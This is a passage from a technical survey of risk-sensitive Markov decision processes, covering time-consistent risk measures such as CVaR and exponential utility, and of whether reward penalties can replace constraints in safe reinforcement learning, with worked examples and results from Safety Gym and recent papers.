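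Jaquette proved that in a finite MDP, the best plan under the original criterion eventually stops changing. Whether it makes sense for risk aversion to fade with time depends on why the designer discounts. If γ reflects interest, a distant loss has a small present value. But if 1 − γ is the probability that the process stops, later losses are as large as early ones but less likely.

The two readings of γ give the same expected return but different certain equivalents. Suppose the process in Jaquette's example stops after each step with probability 1/2, and rewards count in full. Always taking the second gamble now has a certain equivalent of 1.24, while switching to the first after one round has a certain equivalent of 1.12. A designer who uses γ to represent stopping should therefore include the stopping in the model when using this criterion.

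### Why the exponential criterion is an exception

The coin flips are a counterexample to Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz's claim that, without discounting, the two approaches are equivalent for the whole family of criteria they study. That family includes CVaR, and the coin flips involve no discounting, yet the two approaches give scores of 0.5 and 0. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz base their claim on two properties, that adding a sure amount to a gamble adds the same amount to its value and that a sure amount is worth itself. These properties let the decision maker take known rewards out of an evaluation, but not merge two evaluations into one.

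The claim is true for the exponential criterion. At θ = 1, each coin is worth 0.38 and the pair is worth 0.76 by either approach.

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, prove that almost no other criterion behaves this way. They assume the monotonicity and translation requirements from the discussion of coherent measures, and three further conditions:

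- The value today depends only on the probability distribution of the total.
- A gamble that may lose something and can't win anything has a negative value.
- The criterion is time consistent.

Only the exponential criterion meets all of these. Its limiting cases are the average (θ = 0) and the worst case (as θ grows without limit), and they are the only coherent measures among its risk-averse and limiting forms. A coherent, time-consistent measure of the total therefore has to ignore either risk, as the average does, or probability, as the worst case does.

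The proof builds gambles out of small coin flips. Each flip moves a running total up or down by a tiny amount, and a fixed compensation added at each step makes the step worth exactly zero to the decision maker. The size of the compensation determines θ. By time consistency, the decision maker values the whole process at its starting total, whatever rule decides when it stops.

The lottery ticket pays 1,000 with probability 0.05. If the compensation corresponds to θ = 0.001, a running total that starts at 32.1 reaches 1,000 before 0 with a probability of about 0.05. If the total stops when it reaches either value, it has the same distribution as the ticket's payout, so the ticket must also be worth 32.1, its certain equivalent. Kupper and Schachermayer extend this argument to every bounded gamble.

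Beiglböck and colleagues show that two steps are enough for the result, but they question the condition that only the distribution matters, which ignores when the decision maker learns the outcome. Two coin tosses have the same distribution whether the gambler sees the results one at a time or both at the end.

If the value may also depend on how information arrives, many more criteria are time consistent. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that, under a continuity condition, these are exactly the criteria computed backwards from the end by applying a one-step measure at each step to the distribution of the next value. For example, if the one-step measure is CVaR, the sealed box scores 0.5 and the visible coins score 0.

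### A risk measure at every step

Cheridito and Kupper (2010), in *Composition of Time-Consistent Dynamic Monetary Risk Measures in Discrete Time*, had already shown that every time-consistent measure is a chain of one-step measures. Such chains are called nested risk measures. Ruszczyński (2010), in *Risk-Averse Dynamic Programming for Markov Decision Processes*, applied them to MDPs. In the Bellman equation, a one-step risk measure ρ takes the place of the average:

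$$V(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma\, \rho\big(V(s')\big) \Big\}$$

Here $s'$ is the random next state. The agent needs only one number per state, as in an ordinary MDP, and a stationary policy is optimal under the usual conditions.

Suppose the pump has its original rewards and ρ is CVaR at α = 1/2. A breakdown has a probability of 1/4, so breakdowns make up half of the worst half of outcomes. The operator therefore makes the same choice as a robust operator who allows for a breakdown probability of up to 1/2, and runs the pump gently. In general, that upper limit is the smaller of 0.25/α and 1, and the operator runs the pump gently only when α is below about 0.76.

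Value iteration works as before. Policy iteration is more complicated. The worst-case probabilities depend on the values the agent is calculating, so the equations for evaluating a policy are no longer linear. Ruszczyński solves them with a version of Newton's method.

Without discounting, the nested value can be infinite even when the average is finite. Suppose a machine costs 1 for each day in set-up and stays there overnight with probability 0.9. The total cost is 10 on average and 16.6 on average over the worst half of runs. The step-by-step calculation at α = 1/2 counts only the worst half of outcomes each night. Set-up continues in all of them, so the nested value is infinite. Çavuş and Ruszczyński (2012), in *Risk-Averse Control of Undiscounted Transient Markov Models*, give conditions that exclude such cases and apply the method to an organ transplant problem.

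### Keeping the total and enlarging the state

An agent that judges the total usually has to keep the reward so far, $y$, in its state. When rewards are discounted, Bäuerle and Rieder's method in *More Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* also adds the discount that applies to the next reward, $z$. For a utility function $u$, the equation is

$$V(s,y,z) = \max_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; V\big(s',\; y + z\,r(s,a),\; \gamma z\big)$$

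The agent receives nothing along the way and $u(y)$ at the end.

With exponential utility, the optimal choice depends on $z$ but not on $y$. In Jaquette's example, the optimal rule is to take the second gamble while $z$ is above 0.456 and the first one afterwards. This rule is the same in every round, so the plan that varied from round to round is stationary in the enlarged state.

Enlarging the state can also add little computation for power utilities, such as the square root. Bäuerle and Rieder consider a gambler who stakes part of their capital on each of a series of games. The capital already includes past winnings, so the gambler doesn't have to track them separately. With a 60% chance of winning each game and a square-root utility, the best stake is the fraction $a$ of the capital that maximizes $0.6\sqrt{1+a} + 0.4\sqrt{1-a}$. This is about 38% in every game, regardless of how much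 the gambler has or how many games remain.

In most problems the enlarged state adds computation, but it lets the agent optimize the average utility of the total and remain time consistent. Solving the problem again with the same $u$ and the current $y$ gives the same plan. Kupper and Schachermayer prove that, without the translation requirement and under some technical conditions, the time-consistent criteria based on the distribution of the total are exactly the certain equivalents of utility functions.

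CVaR is not among them. Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR tracks how much of a target remains, and the agent can follow its plan consistently as long as it keeps that target. An agent that instead recalculates the CVaR of the remaining return chooses a new target, which is why the gambler sold the second coin.

### Recent attempts to simplify the calculation

In *Approximate Solution of Infinite-horizon Risk-sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, Zhang, Sinha and colleagues avoid the continuous enlarged state for the discounted exponential criterion. Because risk aversion fades with time under this criterion, they look for a plan that varies for the first $N$ periods and then repeats one rule. Their methods come as close to the optimum as the user wants, and $N$ grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy.

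For γ = 1/2, θ = 1 and costs of at most 1 per step, their formula for value iteration gives $N = 11$ at a tolerance of 0.01, and 18 at a tolerance a hundred times smaller. At γ = 0.99, the first figure rises to about 10,900. The tolerance applies to the average of $e^{\theta \times \text{cost}}$, which can be as large as $e^{100}$, so an error of 0.01 is then an extremely strict standard. (Zhang and colleagues call this case risk-seeking, but an agent that minimizes this average is averse to variable costs.)

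For CVaR, Yinlam Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 to track a risk level between 0 and 1 instead of the remaining target, which has no such bounds. In the coin example, the level starts at 1/2 and changes with the result of the first coin. If the first coin pays 0, the level can rise to 1, and the gambler then judges the second coin by its plain average of 0.5. If the first coin pays 1, the level falls to 0 and that branch no longer counts toward the score. The result is 0.5, the correct score for the total.

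The method can fail when the agent has a choice. Suppose a fair coin leads either to a sure 5 or to a state where the agent chooses between a sure 4 and an even chance of 0 or 10. At α = 1/2, the CVaR of the total is 4 if the agent takes the sure 4, and 2.5 if it gambles. The level-based calculation gives 4.17, which no policy can achieve.

The calculation in effect lets an opponent set the level and the agent respond to it. At level 1 the agent would gamble, since the average is 5, and at low levels it would take the 4. The opponent's best choice is 5/6, which gives 4.17. In a real run, the agent isn't told a level. It chooses one action, and that action determines the worst half of the outcomes.

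*On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* traces earlier failures to this mismatch. Godbout and Durand prove that the calculated value of a policy is never below its true CVaR, and that the two are equal if the policy ignores the level. They describe an MDP in which initial levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all lead to the same state at level 0.5, where each requires a different action. Therefore no single policy based on state and level can be best for every α, and they advise training a separate policy for each. A policy that tracks the remaining target avoids this conflict, because different initial levels can lead to different targets.

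### Who looks at the intermediate values

The best argument for judging risk on the total is that the owner often cares only about the total. An investor saving for retirement can understand "the average over the worst 5% of runs", but a nested CVaR doesn't correspond to any fixed share of runs. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz also find the total easier to interpret.

A nested score also depends on how the designer divides time into steps. The score is 0.5 if one step contains both coin flips and 0 if each flip is its own step. An engineer who switches from daily to hourly steps and keeps the same α may get a much more cautious machine, even though the risk is the same.

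Judging risk at every step makes more sense when the intermediate positions have consequences of their own. For example, a bank may have to hold reserves against its remaining risk after the first flip, before the total is known. The nested approach also prevents past luck from changing how careful the agent is. Under a CVaR of the total, an agent whose run has already gone badly may stop being risk-averse, as the gambler does after a first payment of 0. That would be a poor rule for a delivery drone that has damaged a parcel and still has to fly home over a crowd.

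Time inconsistency is a weaker objection to judging risk on the total when a machine follows the policy than when a person does. A designer can compute a policy for the total once, and the machine will follow it while keeping track of the target or the reward so far. The plan is reversed only if something recalculates the criterion from scratch partway through. But many controllers replan at every step, so their designers need either a nested risk measure or a way to carry the original target forward.

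## Whether a penalty in the reward can replace a safety constraint

To make an agent avoid harm, a designer who has decided how to measure it can either subtract a penalty from the reward for each unit of harm or set a limit on harm, as in a constrained MDP, and have the agent maximize its reward within that limit. Some researchers hold that a large enough penalty makes ordinary reward maximization safe, while others hold that a limit expresses something that no fixed penalty can.

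### Two policies and a limit

Suppose policy A earns a reward of 10 at a cost of 1, policy B earns a reward of 4 at a cost of 0, and the expected cost must not exceed 0.5. The agent can toss a coin before each run, following A on heads and B on tails. This mixture has an expected cost of 0.5 and earns 7 on average, which is the most the agent can earn within the limit.

If the designer replaces the limit with a penalty per unit of cost, the scores are as follows:

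| Penalty | A | B | Equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |

The agent chooses A when the penalty is below 6 and B when it is above 6. At exactly 6, every mixture of the two ties, including the one that always follows A and breaks the limit. No penalty makes the agent prefer the equal mixture to all the others.

But it is debatable whether the mixture is safe. If a cost of 1 stands for an injury, half of its runs still injure somebody. A person who considers an injury worse than losing 6 should always choose B, and a person who considers it less bad should always choose A. The mixture is uniquely best only because of the limit. Choosing it makes sense if the limit reflects an external constraint, such as a workshop that can repair only one pump for every two runs, but less sense if the designer picked 0.5 to express roughly that injuries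 are bad.

A limit does have the practical advantage of not depending on the scale of the reward. If somebody doubles all the rewards, A earns 20 and B earns 8, and the penalty at which the agent switches rises from 6 to 12. A penalty of 8, which used to select B, now selects A, while the limit of 0.5 still selects the equal mixture.

The right penalty coefficient also depends on the scale of the cost. In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026), an agent explores as widely as possible while avoiding holes. Lowering the cost of a hole meant that a larger coefficient was needed to get similar results.

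### When a large penalty is enough

A penalty can best replace a constraint when the limit is zero. In the example, a designer who tolerates no harm wants B, and any penalty above 6 selects it. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this result for systems without randomness in which an agent must never enter a set of failure states. If failure always occurs within some fixed time of becoming unavoidable, there is a finite penalty above which every policy that maximizes the penalized return avoids failure whenever possible and earns as much as any safe policy can. In theory, raising the penalty further has no downside.

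The threshold can be very large because the agent discounts the penalty. Suppose an unsafe action earns 1 per step for $T$ steps and then ends in a crash, while the safe alternative earns nothing. The unsafe action is worse only if the penalty $p$ satisfies

$$p > \frac{1-\gamma^T}{(1-\gamma)\,\gamma^T}$$

At γ = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 19 if the crash comes after 10 steps and 1,930 if it comes after 50. Massiani and colleagues therefore advise designers to penalize the earliest sign that failure has become unavoidable. In their satellite simulation, with γ = 0.6 and a reward of at most 1 per step, a penalty of 111 was needed to keep the satellite from crashing or drifting out of radio range.

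When outcomes are random, there may be no finite penalty large enough to enforce a safety constraint. Suppose a robot can choose any speed $v$ between 0 and 1, earns $v$, and has an accident with probability $v^2$. With a penalty $p$ for an accident, its expected score is $v - pv^2$, which is highest at $v = 1/(2p)$. The robot drives more slowly as the penalty rises, but no finite penalty makes it stop. If it could choose from only a few speeds, including 0, a large enough penalty would make it stop.

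In some problems every policy carries some risk. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, for example, the agent can always slip. A huge penalty then makes the agent minimize risk, however much this reduces its return. Massiani and colleagues make the best case for penalties, but like the advocates of constraints, they expect penalties to give worse policies in such problems and recommend a limit on risk instead. They also show, with an example much like the one with A and B, that penalties are unsuited to any limit above zero.

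Some popular learning algorithms also reward the agent for acting randomly, to help it explore. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr et al., 2025) shows that no finite penalty is then exact, even in a deterministic system. The best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{q/\alpha}$, where $q$ is the action's value and the temperature $\alpha$ sets the weight on randomness, so all actions, including unsafe ones, keep some probability.

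At α = 1, an agent choosing between two actions takes the unsafe one about once in 3,000 steps if that action is worth 8 less than the safe one. If the agent faces this choice at every step, more than a quarter of its 1,000-step runs contain a violation. If a larger penalty widens the gap to 16, about 1 run in 9,000 contains one.

The 2025 paper proves that larger penalties bring the policy arbitrarily close to the best safe one. Once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state is also the same as under the constraint, so the designer can train with randomness and deploy a policy that always takes the most likely action. On a grid with a cliff, raising the temperature, which makes the policy more random, kept the agent's most likely path further from the edge because fewer actions are safe there, but the agent took longer to reach its target.

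### Zero duality gap

For limits above zero, the main theoretical argument for penalties comes from the Lagrange method, which charges a price λ for cost above the limit and gives credit for cost below it. In the example, A exceeds the limit by 0.5 and B stays 0.5 below it, so the best score at price λ is

$$D(\lambda) = \max\{10 - 0.5\lambda,\; 4 + 0.5\lambda\}$$

This score is never lower than the best return within the limit, because the penalty term never lowers the score of a policy that meets the limit and may raise it. The score is 9 at λ = 2 and at λ = 10, and its lowest value is 7, at λ = 6, which equals the return of the equal mixture. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest score and the best return within the limit, which is zero here.

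*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that this holds for constrained MDPs in general if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy keeps every cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition). In the example, B meets Slater's condition because its cost is 0 and the limit is 0.5.

The proof uses visit frequencies, as the linear program for the pump did. For any two policies, there is a third whose visit frequencies are a weighted average of theirs, so its return and cost are the same weighted average of their returns and costs. Therefore, as the limit gets stricter, each equal tightening lowers the best achievable return by at least as much as the one before, and a single penalty weight can match the trade-off between return and cost at the limit.

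The agent must be able to randomize for this to work. If it could only follow A in every run or B in every run, the best return within the limit would be 4, while the lowest score would still be 7, leaving a gap of 3.

A neural network can't represent every randomized policy, so Paternain and colleagues bound the gap for a network that can imitate any policy to within an error ε. If rewards and costs are at most 1 per step, γ is 0.99 and the penalty weight is 6, the bound is 700ε. An error of 0.01 then allows a gap of up to 7, compared with a highest possible return of 100.

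They acknowledge that most networks in use don't meet this requirement, because these networks output only the mean of a distribution over actions and sometimes its variance. A car controlled by such a network can't steer left of a tree in half its runs and right of it in the other half, because a bell curve that covers both directions equally peaks at the tree.

### Why the right price may not give a safe policy

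Zero duality gap means that, with the right penalty weight λ, the penalized problem has the same optimal value as the constrained one. Training with that weight may still produce a policy that violates the constraint. At λ = 6, for example, always following A scores exactly as well as the equal mixture.

Algorithms that adjust the penalty weight λ during training run into this problem. While λ is below 6, the agent follows A and λ rises. Once λ passes 6, the agent switches to B and λ falls. Averaged over training, the cost can be close to 0.5 and the return close to 7. But an engineer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets either A, which breaks the limit, or B, which gives up 3 units of return.

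*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an agent moves between a base and two regions. The agent must spend at least a third of its time in each region and otherwise as much time as possible at the base. It can do this by choosing at random between the two moves available in each place. When rewards for time in each region replace the time requirements, however, the agent spends half its time at the base if both regions have a lower reward than the base. If one region has the highest reward, the agent stays there forever. If all three rewards are equal, every policy earns the same reward.

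When the reward depends only on where the agent is, constrained reinforcement learning can solve problems that no fixed weighting of rewards can. But if the agent also remembered how long it had spent in each region, a designer could reward it for visiting regions where it had spent less time than required.

Their own remedy works much like this. The agent learns a policy for every combination of penalty weights, and the weights keep changing after training. Each region's weight rises while the agent spends less time there than required and falls while it spends more, so the weight tracks the accumulated shortfall. In a simulation with four regions that needed 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met every requirement.

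An ordinary learner that updates its policy and penalty weights together reacts much more slowly. In the three-state example, the policy switched about 8,000 runs after the penalty weight crossed the threshold.

The guarantee for the changing penalty weights covers the average over one very long run. This suits a patrol robot, but it offers little protection from a robot that could injure somebody, because the robot could do so today and still satisfy the constraint on average by behaving more safely later.

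### Penalties that depend on the limit

A penalty can reproduce the equal mixture if the designer applies it to the expected cost above the limit instead of to each unit of cost. If the agent follows A with probability $q$, it then maximizes

$$4 + 6q - \rho\max(0,\; q - 0.5)$$

For any ρ above 6, the only optimal $q$ is 0.5. This works because the penalty has a sharp corner at the limit. With a smooth penalty of $\rho(q-0.5)^2$ above the limit, the optimal $q$ is $0.5 + 3/\rho$ for ρ of at least 6, so at ρ = 100 the agent still exceeds the limit by 0.03. *CSPO* (2026) notes that smooth penalties typically become exact only as the coefficient goes to infinity, and that large coefficients make learning noisier and the agent overcautious.

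The corner in effect puts the limit back into the objective. Whether the penalty applies depends on the average cost over many runs, so no single step or run determines its amount. It is therefore no longer a penalty in the reward in the usual sense.

Another approach gives the agent a safety budget for each run and includes the remaining budget in its state. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes one such method, by Jiang and colleagues (2024), which leaves the reward unchanged until the budget runs out. The agent then receives, in a single step, a penalty for all the cost it has accumulated so far. This jump is hard for a value function to learn. The method still can't single out the equal mixture of A and B, because every run of A has a cost of exactly 1, so the penalty applies either to all of them or to none.

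Combining penalties with constraints can even reward violations. Some methods enforce a constraint by treating a run as if it might end, with a probability that rises with the size of the violation. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) points out that this scales down penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for its task and a penalty of 4 for excessive effort, for a total of −3. If it violates a constraint and the probability of ending rises to 0.75, the total becomes −0.75, so the robot gains from the violation. The paper avoids this by making every reward term zero or positive, for example by rewarding low effort instead of penalizing high effort.

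### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) proposes constrained reinforcement learning as the standard approach to safe exploration. It accompanies OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a set of simulated environments for measuring how well agents respect safety constraints while they learn. The paper makes two arguments against fixed penalties. First, a designer can't convert a desired level of safety into the right penalty before training. If the penalty is too small, the agent behaves unsafely, and if too large, the agent may learn nothing. Second, a penalty that leads to a safe final policy doesn't make the agent safe during training.

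The first argument is convincing whenever the limit is above zero. The second argument also applies to constraints, because writing down a limit doesn't keep an untrained agent within it. The algorithm has to do that, and it may need a lot of data.

Mestres and colleagues show that the violation throughout training is at most the bias in the algorithm's estimates plus a sampling error. Suppose costs lie between −1 and 1, and the designer wants the error in the estimated cost to stay below 0.01 over 1,000 updates with 95% confidence. Their formula requires about 226,000 runs for every update, and a second condition, on the gradient, requires more runs as the number of policy parameters grows.

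Ray and colleagues also answer the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want out of the reward and into the cost. They accept that a designer can get the cost wrong, but conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. The same cost could serve as a penalty, but the designer would have to choose a new coefficient for every task with a different reward scale.

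Safety Gym contains 18 benchmark environments, whose layouts change at random from run to run so that an agent can't memorize a safe path. It scores an algorithm on three measures:

- the return of the final policy
- whether the final policy's average cost is within the limit
- the average cost per step over the whole of training

Ray and colleagues tested two standard algorithms that ignore costs, along with versions of both that add an adaptive Lagrange penalty. They also tested Achiam's own Constrained Policy Optimization, which calculates a new penalty coefficient at each update. To their surprise, it did poorly compared with the Lagrange versions.

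Massiani and colleagues cite Safety Gym results of this kind as evidence that penalties work in practice. But the successful penalties in Ray and colleagues' tests changed during training in response to a limit. The only algorithms with a fixed penalty were those that ignored costs, where the penalty was zero. The results therefore suggest that a simple way of enforcing a limit works better than a more complicated one, but they don't show whether a designer could do without the limit.

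### Results from 2026

Adaptive penalties have done less well in more recent experiments. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains a controller to go as long as possible between control updates, to save communication. One version checks one step ahead and overrides unsafe choices. The other uses the same check to apply an adaptive Lagrange penalty instead of an override. The tasks were balancing a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor.

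| | Adaptive penalty | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Hard violations, quadrotor, best saved policy | 35.4% | 0 |
| Hard violations, quadrotor, final policy | 59.4% | 0 |
| Hard violations, pendulum, final policy | 43.5% ± 48.6 | 0 |

The best policies trained with the penalty also scored 21 to 52% lower on the interval between updates. The pendulum result averages 43.5%, but its spread suggests that some training runs produced a controller that violated the constraint almost all the time, while others produced one that hardly ever did.

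The override blocks exactly the choices that count as violations, so it would produce zero violations with any policy. The controller also achieved longer intervals, which is more informative because one might expect an override to make it less efficient.

Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, address the instability of adaptive penalties. Besides the swings in the penalty's weight, they suspect a second cause. The agent has little experience of safe behaviour, so its estimates of the reward for such behaviour may be unreliable.

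When an action's predicted cost exceeds the limit, their algorithm also samples small changes to the action, looks for one with a lower predicted excess and trains the policy towards it. On several tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, they report far fewer violations and smaller swings in cost, with similar or better returns.

Both papers study penalties that adjust during training. They show that enforcing a limit with such a penalty can fail badly, but they do not show how a well-chosen fixed penalty would compare.

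### How the measure of safety changes the ranking

Safety Gym evaluates the final policy by its average cost, and a different definition of safety can rank policies differently. The robot from the earlier ditch example has a violation in 1% of its runs but an average cost of 1. A robot that touches a hazard once in 40% of its runs has an average cost of 0.4. Only the second robot meets a limit of 0.5 on average cost, while only the first meets a limit of 5% on the probability of any violation.

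The ranking of algorithms can also depend on whether accidents during training count. An algorithm that explores recklessly and then settles on an excellent policy does well on final average cost but badly on cost over all of training. *Learning When to Act* measures how often violations happen rather than how serious they are, so a quadrotor that briefly leaves its permitted range counts the same as one that hits the ground.

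### An experiment to compare them

To find out whether a fixed penalty can replace a constraint in practice, researchers would have to test both with the same learning algorithm and the same total amount of training. For the penalty, that total should include every run used to search for a good coefficient, and the accidents in those runs should count too.

The tasks should include some in which a policy can avoid harm entirely and others in which every policy carries some risk. After training, the researchers should keep the same penalty coefficient and cost limit, change the scale of the reward or move to a related task, and train again without further tuning. For each method they should publish the return, the average cost, the share of runs with any violation and the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. They should also score the policy that an engineer would deploy, not an average over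 training.

The theory predicts that a large fixed penalty will work well in tasks where the agent can avoid harm entirely. In other tasks, it predicts that designers will need a new coefficient after most changes to the reward. If one coefficient kept agents close to the limit in all the tasks, with returns similar to those of constrained agents, designers would have little practical reason to prefer constraints.
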